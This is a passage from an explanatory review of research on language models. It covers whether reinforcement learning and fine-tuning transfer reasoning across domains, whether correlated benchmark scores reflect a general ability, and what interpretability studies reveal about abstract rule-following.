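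Both copies improved on the other reasoning tests, but most of the gain came from one planning test, ACPBench. The base model scored 10.7% on it and both copies scored above 65%. Such a large gain after either kind of training suggests that the base model had often failed to answer in the required form. The index divides by the starting score, so ACPBench affects it far more than the other tests do. The formula gives about 84 for reinforcement learning and 86 for fine-tuning when applied to the published scores, though the paper reports 79.6 and 68.6. Without ACPBench, the figures are about 15 and 0, so the transfer is much smaller than the index suggests. Reinforcement learning still did better, raising the programming score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 21.9%.

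Huan and colleagues explain the difference by how much each method changes the model. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from text it wrote itself, so training mostly adjusts the probabilities of things it already tended to write. Fine-tuning trains it to reproduce another model's text token by token. When asked for an email telling a boss that the writer was quitting, the fine-tuned copy used 158 tokens that would not have been the base model's first choice, including many stray words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", while the copy trained by reinforcement learning used 14 such tokens. The explanation is plausible, but the fact that the damaged copy changed more doesn't prove that the larger change caused the damage.

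The contrast also depends on what the worked solutions contain. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* that fine-tuning on short solutions lowered a model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by 7% in relative terms. A different model, fine-tuned on only 817 long solutions that included checks and corrections, gained 10% on GPQA and 12% on a logic test. It also wrote longer answers in other subjects, so it seems to have learned a habit of working through problems.

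Zhou and colleagues found even larger gains from reinforcement learning, 47% and 70% on the same two tests, but they started with a smaller model, so the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison of two training stages on one 4-billion-parameter model. Training on counterexamples improved results on standard mathematics tests in the reinforcement stage but not in the imitation stage.

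### Which domains benefit

Reinforcement learning in one domain doesn't always improve performance in others. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models on 16 tests. On average, the trained models gained 2.87 percentage points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.19 points in other domains.

Individual models varied widely around those averages. Outside their training domains, one model lost 28 points and another gained 24. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the domains they had trained on, so their results can't show whether improvement in one domain carries over to others.

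Hu and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 questions each, one in mathematics, one in programming and one in knowledge-heavy subjects. Training in mathematics helped with programming but hurt performance on the knowledge-heavy tests, which covered law, medicine and finance. No copy made a statistically significant gain across all the tests outside its own domain.

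They conclude that training transfers between domains that share a pattern of reasoning, as mathematics and programming share fixed logical steps. This resembles Thorndike and Woodworth's idea of identical elements. The conclusion fits the third copy less well, because training on knowledge-heavy questions made that copy worse at those questions but better at mathematics. Hu and colleagues suggest this happened because the looser kind of reasoning includes the stricter kind. A simpler explanation is that this model's performance in mathematics was easy to improve.

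Different starting models may explain much of the disagreement between *Breaking Barriers* and Huan and colleagues. Huan and colleagues started with a model that had only been pretrained. *Breaking Barriers* started with one that had already been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long solutions, so it had less to gain from learning to work step by step. When *Breaking Barriers* repeated the mathematics training with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, that model gained 1.4 points outside mathematics.

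In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning, each on 5,000 problems from a different domain. They used the same four domains for testing. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The puzzles came in 36 types. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained during training.

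| Training domain | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, but logic and puzzle scores improved mainly from training in their own domains. Reasoning would therefore appear to transfer freely if we looked only at the mathematics scores, and hardly at all if we looked only at the puzzle scores.

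GPQA's science questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The copy trained on mathematics rose from 10.7% to 19.6%, which is still below guessing. It may have learned to give its answers in the right form more often without learning to reason better about science. Later training can also undo earlier gains. A copy trained on science scored 38.3%, but fell to 25.4% after further training on mathematics.

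The largest of these experiments found a similar pattern. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on six domains. Performance in mathematics, programming and science benefited from training in other domains. Performance in logic, tables and simulation (predicting what a program will do) improved mainly with training in the same domain. Training on harder problems made the 7-billion-parameter model more specialised. It scored 5.9 points higher on a mathematics competition than it did after training on problems of mixed difficulty, but 9.2 points lower on an easy programming test.

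Some domains outside the usual three help one another. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while the same amount of training on mathematics raised them by 5.0. MBZUAI's article about a study done there, *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025), therefore goes too far when it says that study's findings show that reasoning in AI is a collection of domain-specific skills.

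Mathematics is not always easy to improve, either. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training in one domain raised the guaranteed minimum accuracy in another in nine of twelve train-test pairings. Mathematics was the most useful domain to train on, but it benefited least from training in the others. The direction of transfer evidently depends on the starting model and the problems as well as on the domains.

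### From puzzles to hard mathematics

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) report perhaps the most striking case of transfer in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on four kinds of grid puzzle and tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 very difficult mathematics problems. The model first learned to imitate correct puzzle solutions written by a DeepSeek model. They then trained one copy with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with reinforcement learning that included a bonus for unusual correct solutions.

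| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 16% |
| Imitation of puzzle solutions | 2.7% | 23% |
| Imitation, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the bonus | 3.2% | 36% |

To find out what had transferred, Maniparambil and colleagues built a classifier that sorted passages of the model's reasoning into types. Before training, the model almost never proposed a guess to test or abandoned a failed approach when it attempted the mathematics problems. After training to imitate the puzzle solutions, it made about two such guesses per attempt and sometimes backtracked. Ordinary reinforcement learning then led it to calculate and check for longer stretches, but cut guesses by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The bonus restored much of both. Guessing, checking and abandoning failed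 approaches are useful in almost any hard problem, so they are good candidates for a general skill.

The result is less impressive for anyone who needs an answer, because the best copy still solved only about 3% of the problems in a single attempt. The extra seven points from the bonus represent seven problems, and luck may account for some of them. The puzzle training also wasn't fully separate from mathematics, because the base model's earlier training had already included a good deal of it, and the DeepSeek model may have learned to guess and check on mathematics before doing so on puzzles.

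On AIME 2025, an easier competition, imitation alone raised the single-attempt score from 9.4% to 27.0%, and ordinary reinforcement learning added only 2.6 points. Imitation can therefore transfer well when the imitated solutions contain useful habits, as Zhou and colleagues also found.

### Transfer within mathematics

A model could fail to carry its skills from mathematics to law because it knows little law. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty in *OMEGA* by testing transfer within mathematics. They generated problems from templates, trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time, and then tested it on three kinds of new problem.

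Some test problems were harder versions of problems the model had practised. For example, a model might learn to count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon, then be tested on a twelve-sided figure. Training helped on these harder versions, but unevenly. On one type of logic puzzle, accuracy rose by 61 points at the practised level of difficulty and by 53 points on harder versions. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the practised level and by 8 points on harder versions.

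Others combined two skills that the model had practised separately. For example, the model practised finding the highest common factor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials. The test asked for the greatest common divisor of

$$x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1 = (x^2+1)(x^3-1) \quad\text{and}\quad x^4 - 3x^2 - 4 = (x^2+1)(x^2-4)$$

Once the solver has factored both polynomials, the shared factor $x^2+1$ is easy to see. Training did not improve the model's score on this combination of skills, and it usually raised scores on other combinations by only a few points, even where the model had become good at both skills separately.

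The last kind required a new method. In training, the model went through cases to count the words that can be made from a small stock of letters. In the test, it had to count the words of length $n$ that can be made from three letters when there are only $n-1$ copies of each. Going through cases is laborious here. It is quicker to take the $3^n$ words possible with unlimited copies and subtract the three that repeat a single letter $n$ times, since only those break the limit, which gives $3^n - 3$.

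On problems like this, accuracy mostly stayed near zero after training. It rose by 10 points on one set, but the model was still using the old method and solved only the problems simple enough for that method to work. On another set, about the rank of a matrix, training lowered accuracy from 70% to 40%. Practice had apparently made the model more likely to use the familiar method.

Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves familiar strategies but does not readily produce new ones. Their results support this conclusion for the model and amount of training tested. They also show that a model can improve a great deal at two kinds of mathematics without learning to combine them. They do not show what much larger systems can discover.

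### Drawing out old skills or creating new ones

Even when training in one domain improves reasoning in another, it may not have taught the model anything new. The model may have learned a skill during pretraining but seldom used it, and the extra training may only have made it use the skill more often. Researchers call this eliciting an ability rather than creating one.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

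$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 2%. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, its average score has risen from 11% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each, where one success is enough, the base model averages about 96% and the trained model 50%. Training has made the model more reliable on the first problem but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

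Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 questions that it rarely solved, and for 24 of them they found at least one solution with sound reasoning. They also found that training a model to imitate a stronger one did expand the range of problems it could solve.

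Their further claim, that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model, rests partly on weaker evidence, because they measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions for only two problems. An ability that appears once in a hundred attempts is also of little use unless something can pick out the right attempt, so making it dependable is a real improvement even if it isn't a new skill.

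Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, provide good evidence that mathematical skill is easy to draw out. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers, and another on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, where a second model scored the quality of each response without an answer key.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) |
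|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% |
| Mathematics problems | 79.8% | 82.9% |
| Chat requests | 79.2% | 82.3% |

Both kinds of training probably helped the model use its existing knowledge better, since 5,000 chat requests are unlikely to have taught it as much mathematics as 5,000 mathematics problems did. Tidier formatting can't explain all of the improvement, because reasoning errors on the mathematics test fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20% in both copies. The scoring model may also have rewarded sound reasoning, although its instructions didn't call for this.

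A gain in mathematics is weak evidence that training has created a general ability, because pretraining included a great deal of mathematics and almost any training that encourages careful work may improve the score. The gain is therefore likely whether or not the training taught a general skill. Yang and colleagues suggest the same explanation for why all four of their domains helped with mathematics. A gain on logic or puzzles would be stronger evidence, because the models had probably seen fewer such problems. In their experiment, training in other domains added at most 13 points to logic and 4 to puzzles.

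Reinforcement learning can probably create skills too. MBZUAI reports that Cheng and colleagues' models could solve a wider range of logic puzzles after training that included such puzzles, and the 32-billion-parameter model kept solving more of them up to 256 attempts. Yin and colleagues' trained models stayed ahead of the base model on competition mathematics up to 32 attempts, though Yue and colleagues sometimes saw the base model catch up only after more attempts than that. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model's abilities if the training follows a curriculum, or planned sequence.

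But a model that learns logic from logic problems hasn't shown transfer between domains. In most of these experiments, the skills that transferred furthest were ones the model had probably partly learned already, and the clearest new skills came from practice in the same domain. The puzzle experiment is the best exception, but even there the model already knew the mathematics it needed.

Even if later training only elicits abilities the model already had, the model may still have a general reasoning ability. Pretraining might have produced a general ability that later training brings out in many domains, or many separate skills that all benefit from more careful work. Scores would rise together in either case, so it's hard to tell from these experiments which is true.

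### Would larger models transfer more?

All these experiments used small open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Within that range, size made little difference to transfer. Cheng and colleagues saw very similar patterns at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the domains they had trained on, without a matching gain in other domains.

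Extending this to the leading models would be risky, because they are much larger and train on far more kinds of problem. Broad training might help a model find methods that many domains share. It might also make transfer less necessary, because a model trained on every kind of problem in a test doesn't need skills from other domains. Cheng and colleagues found that training on all six domains together usually matched or beat training on the tested domain alone, so a developer who wants a good all-round model has good reason to mix them.

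That makes a leading model's range of successes poor evidence about transfer. Astra's efficient play in unfamiliar games suggests that some skills carry over at that scale, but it isn't a controlled comparison. A developer could run one by training two copies of a leading model, leaving every logic problem out of one copy's reinforcement learning, and testing both on logic.

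## Do correlated benchmark scores show one general ability?

Training experiments follow one model through extra practice, but researchers can also compare many finished models. If the models that do best at mathematics also tend to do best at law, programming and reading, a single ability might explain all four results. Spearman concluded in 1904 that people have such a general ability, and researchers have recently looked for the same pattern in models' benchmark scores.

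### From a table of scores to a general factor

Suppose five models take three tests, with these invented scores in per cent:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The first step is to work out how strongly each pair of tests correlates across the models. Here every pair has a correlation of 0.7, which gives the correlation matrix

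$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.7 & 0.7\\ 0.7 & 1 & 0.7\\ 0.7 & 0.7 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Psychologists call a matrix with only positive correlations a positive manifold.

Principal component analysis then rescales each test to have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, so the three tests have a total variance of 3. Next, it finds the weighted sum of the tests whose variance across models is largest, called the first component. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give a larger variance. In this table the best weights are equal, so a model's position on the first component depends only on its average. The first component has a variance, or eigenvalue, of 1 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.4, which is 80% of the total. If the tests were uncorrelated, the first component would explain only a third.

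Factor analysis is a close relative that allows for error in each test:

$$\text{score} = \text{loading} \times \text{factor} + \text{part specific to the test}$$

The loading is how strongly the test depends on the factor. A general factor is one that all the tests load on.

A component that explains 80% of the variance does not by itself show a single ability. Models A, B and C have the same average but quite different strengths, and among those three alone every pair of tests has a correlation of −0.5. The positive correlations come entirely from D and E, which are better than the others at everything. The table would look the same whether developers gave D and E one powerful ability or trained them in mathematics, programming and law separately.

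The percentage also depends on how many tests there are. If every pair among $K$ tests has the same positive correlation $r$, the first component explains

$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

of the variance. With $r$ = 0.7, that is 80% for three tests but 72.5% for twelve, so percentages from studies of different sizes are not directly comparable.

### The pattern in real models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, history, ethics and health. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed most of them for being too similar to others. All the correlations between tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, whereas the usual average for people is between 0.45 and 0.50. A general factor explained about 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50%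 in people.

The test with the highest loading on this factor, 0.96, combined questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics. This does not by itself justify treating mathematics as a sign of general ability, because the test correlated more strongly with questions about health (0.86) than with two other mathematics tests (0.63 and 0.73). Those two tests were short and therefore less precise, but Spearman's correction for imprecision raises their correlations only to about 0.70 and 0.89, compared with 0.91 for health. Kearns explains that if a mathematics test correlates with a geography test as strongly as with other mathematics tests, there is little reason to think it measures anything specifically mathematical.

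Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and avoid the word "intelligence". One reason is that none of the 12 tests involved spatial reasoning, which broad tests of human intelligence include. Another is that intelligence tests are supposed to present new problems, while a model may do well because of what it was trained on. In that case the factor would measure achievement, as a school exam does. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement.

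Later studies found the same pattern in newer models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, and one factor explained 75% of the variance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations, which compare only the order in which two benchmarks place the models. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (One paragraph of its explanation swaps the two figures, but its summary gives them in this order.)

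Knowing how a model does on one benchmark therefore tells us a good deal about how it will do on others. Epoch AI uses this to combine 39 benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from educational testing. Each model $m$ has an ability $\theta_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $d_b$ and a slope $a_b$, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. In its basic form, the expected score is

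$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(\theta_m-d_b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The index can place two models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that the index's predictions match the actual scores very closely.

### Why good models are good at everything

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes the claim that scores on different tests rise and fall together from the claim that a single ability makes them do so. The phrase "general factor" tends to blur the two. The studies above establish only the first claim, and models' scores might be correlated for several other reasons.

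The most obvious explanation for the correlation is the models' age. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark whose results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those two in the same order, so including both raises the benchmark's correlation with every other benchmark. Among 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, Krakauer found that release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. When Krakauer subtracted this trend, the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%, so release date explains only part of the correlation.

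Developers also train their models on much of the same internet text, and they work on many benchmarks at once. Google's announcement of Gemini 3, for example, included results on 19 benchmarks. A company with more money can buy more data and training in every subject, and its model will rank high in every subject even if learning one doesn't help it with another.

Model size is another possible explanation, and Kearns examined it most closely. The study used 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Parameter count explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then used each model's size to predict its score on every task and subtracted the prediction. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the level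 found in people.

Kearns proposes a corrected analysis in which model size influences several underlying abilities, those abilities influence the scores, and each task keeps its own error. It also replaces the usual straight line between ability and score with an S-curve, because scores level off near 100% and near the score expected from guessing. With these changes, three main factors replace the single dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Roughly, they cover counting and reading simple formulas, judging sarcasm and causes, and keeping track of several steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for size.

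The results don't quite support that conclusion. When Kearns used the S-curve without size, the three factors were 41%, 37% and 14%. The S-curve alone had broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference. The method also allows the factors to correlate, so a general factor could still lie behind all three. The corrected version predicted scores on left-out tasks somewhat better than a rival method, with an average squared error of 1.16 instead of 1.47, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

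Whether researchers should control for size depends on why larger networks score higher. If larger networks reason better about everything, size is a cause of general ability, and subtracting its effect removes part of what researchers are trying to measure. If larger networks just have room for more separate skills, researchers should subtract it. The correlations alone can't show which is true.

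### One deep ability, or many that developers pay for

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* sets out two explanations for why benchmark scores correlate. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve the model only by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes unrelated work. Developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

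The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained simply to predict text from the web began to beat specialised systems at one language task after another.

A strong general factor in benchmark scores is about equally probable under both explanations, so finding one is little evidence for either explanation over the other.

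Epoch AI therefore looked at what remained after the first component, which explained about half the variance in its data. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at office work and other computer tasks but relatively bad at vision and at the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

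Anthropic had concentrated on programming and on tasks where the model acts by itself, but this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world. The evidence is only slight because the second component barely stood out from what random data would produce, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models. The finding does count against an extreme version of the deep hypothesis, in which no developer can improve one skill without improving all the others equally, but few people would defend that version. A strong general ability with some specialised skills on top would also fit the data.

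A better test would be a benchmark that measures something unusual that developers have had no reason to train for. If models have one deep general ability, it should predict their scores even there. Epoch AI suggests this test but points out that outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tasks would be unusual for a model.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave a version of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test, to ten models that can read images. The models' scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the result is weak evidence against a general factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested the creativity of 83 models in six domains. One factor explained 81.5% of the variance, and it remained after the researchers removed the effect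 of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Creativity therefore seems to be more than a by-product of reasoning. Still, newer and larger models may simply be better in all six domains, so a shared creativity factor is open to the same doubts as a general one.

### Did reasoning models weaken the general factor?

Before reasoning models arrived in late 2024, most developers improved their models by training larger networks on more text. If the new models' heavy training in mathematics and code helped in some subjects but not others, the general factor should have weakened.

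Krakauer reports such a decline. The table shows the share of variance that the first component explained on four benchmarks: general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and programming (HumanEval).

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
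| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% is large, but the 64% comes from only four models. With so few models, the first component would usually explain more than half of the variance even if the scores were unrelated. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample for this period is too small to test.

A fall from 92% to 77% is better supported. It comes from adding GPQA, the test of graduate-level science, and comparing the two middle periods, with seven models in each. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies starting to specialise. Each period is short, so the general improvement of models over time can't explain much of the difference. But the benchmarks were also becoming too easy. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and when most models score near the top of a test, chance has more effect on their ranking. That would weaken the correlations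 even if no company had specialised. The decline also began before the first reasoning models came out, so they can't have started it.

In the second period, the first component was still much larger than chance would produce. Because these models came out within six months of one another, this is good evidence that the general factor doesn't come only from mixing old models with new ones. The models may still have differed a good deal in size and in how much their developers spent on them.

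Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides a trade-off, in which models gain in one area at the expense of another. With the first component removed, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the arithmetic of removing that component explains most of this result. The component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a surplus on one benchmark requires a deficit on others. With five benchmarks, this pushes the average correlation to about −1/4 whatever the models are like. In the invented table, subtracting each model's average leaves correlations of −1/2 for the same reason.

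Correlations stayed positive between competition mathematics and graduate science (0.59) and between school mathematics and programming (0.53), but school mathematics and graduate science had a correlation of −0.80. The two mathematics tests therefore fell into different groups. This grouping is tentative because no second component passed Krakauer's test against chance, but it is a reason to ask which kind of mathematics a claim about "mathematical ability" refers to.

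### The case against ranking minds on one line

Some philosophers object to measuring intelligence on a single scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of both. There are countless goals and environments, and nobody has a principled way to count or weight them. Any formula that combined them into one number would have equally plausible rivals that ranked the same systems differently.

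People seem easy to rank partly because we know what pattern of strengths and weaknesses to expect from them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this familiar intelligence and contrast it with the "strange intelligence" of AI, which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes in the same subject. They compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which reliably fool people, though we don't conclude from this that people lack general intelligence.

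They conclude that sceptics can't use a bizarre failure on one task to show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that enthusiasts can't use a high score on one task, such as an IQ test, to show that it has broadly humanlike abilities.

The argument is strongest when it compares models with people. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model or person with higher ability has a higher expected score on every benchmark. But for several years, ordinary people solved ARC puzzles that most models could not, while the models answered graduate science questions that most people could only guess at. A single ability score for each cannot produce both results. Even the format of a test can change which of them scores higher. Haznitrama and colleagues cite an average human score of 81% on the image version of Raven's matrices. On a text version, people averaged 43% and GPT-5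 scored 54%, and models generally did better with text than with images.

The argument against a single scale is weaker when models are compared only with each other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated, but across language models the correlations are strong. A model's score on one benchmark is therefore evidence about its scores on others, even if it doesn't place models and humans on the same scale.

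Those correlations can't reveal an ability that doesn't vary between the models. ADeLe Team, researchers who propose a different way of evaluating AI, explain that if every model in a sample has an ability, it can't account for any differences between them, so factor analysis won't find it. The same is true of an ability that they all lack. If no language model could plan a week's work, for instance, planning would never show up as a factor, however important it was. A study that finds one factor has therefore found one main way in which those models differed on those tests, which doesn't show how many abilities they have.

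One remedy is to give each model several abilities:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_{b1}\theta_{m1}+a_{b2}\theta_{m2}+\dots-d_b)}}$$

Each benchmark now has a separate weight for each ability, so a person can score higher than a model on puzzles but lower on science questions. Adding abilities always makes it easier to fit existing scores, so the extra abilities are justified only if they improve predictions about new tasks.

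ADeLe Team define 18 scales in advance, such as attention, logical reasoning and several kinds of knowledge, instead of inferring abilities from the scores. They rate how much of each a question demands, and a model's results then show what level of each demand it can handle. The ratings can also be used to check what a benchmark measures. For one mathematics benchmark, only 17% of the abilities involved were both claimed by its designers and actually tested.

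ADeLe Team used these profiles to predict which questions 15 models would get right, on tasks that it had not used to make the predictions. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method gave the model a higher chance of success on the first 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions are useful but far from perfect, and all 15 models date from early 2025 or before.

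### What a mathematics score predicts

Epoch AI's median correlation between benchmarks from different categories is 0.68. If scores roughly follow bell curves, a model that beats another on a mathematics benchmark will also beat it on a benchmark from a different category about 75% of the time. For a second mathematics benchmark, where the correlation is 0.79, the figure is about 80%. The difference is small, so the prediction depends little on whether the second benchmark is also in mathematics.

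These odds apply to pairs picked from all the models compared, old and new, large and small, and they get worse when the models are more alike. In Kearns's data, the correlation of 0.64 between tasks corresponds to odds of about 73%, and the 0.48 that remained after controlling for size corresponds to about 67%. The odds are probably no better for two leading models released in the same month, which are similar in age as well as size. Given Epoch AI's second component, someone who chose between GPT-5 and a Claude model by their advanced mathematics scores could easily have picked the worse one for long tasks on a computer.

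The correlations describe models that developers built in the usual way, with attention to many subjects at once. They can disappear when developers deliberately train a model on one subject. For example, the model that Huan and colleagues fine-tuned only on mathematics got much worse at tests that need little reasoning. A mathematics score is therefore a poor guide to the other abilities of a model trained mainly to do mathematics.

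The prediction also covers only how models rank. A model that leads in mathematics will probably do better than its rivals on a new benchmark but may still do badly, as all the leading models did when ARC-AGI-3 came out. Nobody knows whether the correlation would be close to 0.68 for a benchmark unlike anything developers have worked on, because nearly all the evidence comes from the kinds of test they already try to do well on.

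## What do studies of a model's internal workings add?

Test scores often fit several explanations equally well. A correct answer may come from a rule or a shortcut, and correlated scores may come from one ability or many. Researchers can sometimes tell these apart by looking inside the network.

A small experiment by Li and Webb (2026) illustrates the problem. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, they trained networks to complete sequences of arbitrary tokens. If the tokens were words, one sequence might be "dog cup dog, hat pen". The first three words follow the pattern ABA, so the next word should be "hat". If the first three words were "dog cup cup" (ABB), the next word should be "pen".

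Some networks were trained on sequences in which any token could play either role. For others, half the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B. A network trained on these fixed roles doesn't need to compare tokens. It can learn to answer with the fourth token if the third comes from the first half of the vocabulary, and with the fifth otherwise. Both kinds of network scored close to 100% on new sequences like those in their training. Li and Webb then swapped the two halves, so that tokens that had always been A became B, and vice versa. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the networks trained on fixed roles now failed. The swap made no difference to the other networks.

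### Reading activations and altering them

Almost all language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and neurons, which process the information at a single position.

Researchers can train a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether a sequence follows ABA or ABB, then test it on sequences made of different tokens. They can also check whether sequences with the same rule produce similar activations. Both methods can show that the activations contain information about the rule, but neither shows that the model uses it.

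Researchers test whether a network uses the information by altering its activations and checking whether the answer changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model answered Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found the activity that represented Texas and replaced it with the activity for California from a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered Sacramento. It must have been using the state as an intermediate step, though the researchers found that a more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed to the original answer.

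Li and Webb used the same approach on their networks, swapping the average activations at the third token between rules. In networks trained without fixed roles, the swap changed the answer to the one required by the other rule 98% of the time. In networks trained only on fixed roles, the swap almost never had this effect.

More varied training data made this kind of rule representation more likely. With 100 tokens and two rules, the exchange worked 5% of the time when the network first reached 95% accuracy. With ten rules, it worked 95% of the time. The network's design mattered much less, and even networks without attention heads developed the representation. If large models learn similarly, they may handle a skill abstractly where their training was varied but rely on shortcuts elsewhere.

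### Three stages in a large model

The same kind of task has provided the best evidence of abstract mechanisms in full-sized language models. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, problems such as this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
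| Example | iac | ilege | iac |
| Example | ptest | yi | ptest |
| Problem | ks | ixe | ? |

The answer is "ks", and the model got 95% of such problems right. Yang and colleagues traced its method through three groups of attention heads:

1. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" connect the second "iac" to the first and mark it as an A. They do the same for "ptest". The mark depends on which tokens match, and hardly at all on what the tokens are.
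2. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the marks at the ends of the two examples to predict that the next item is also an A.
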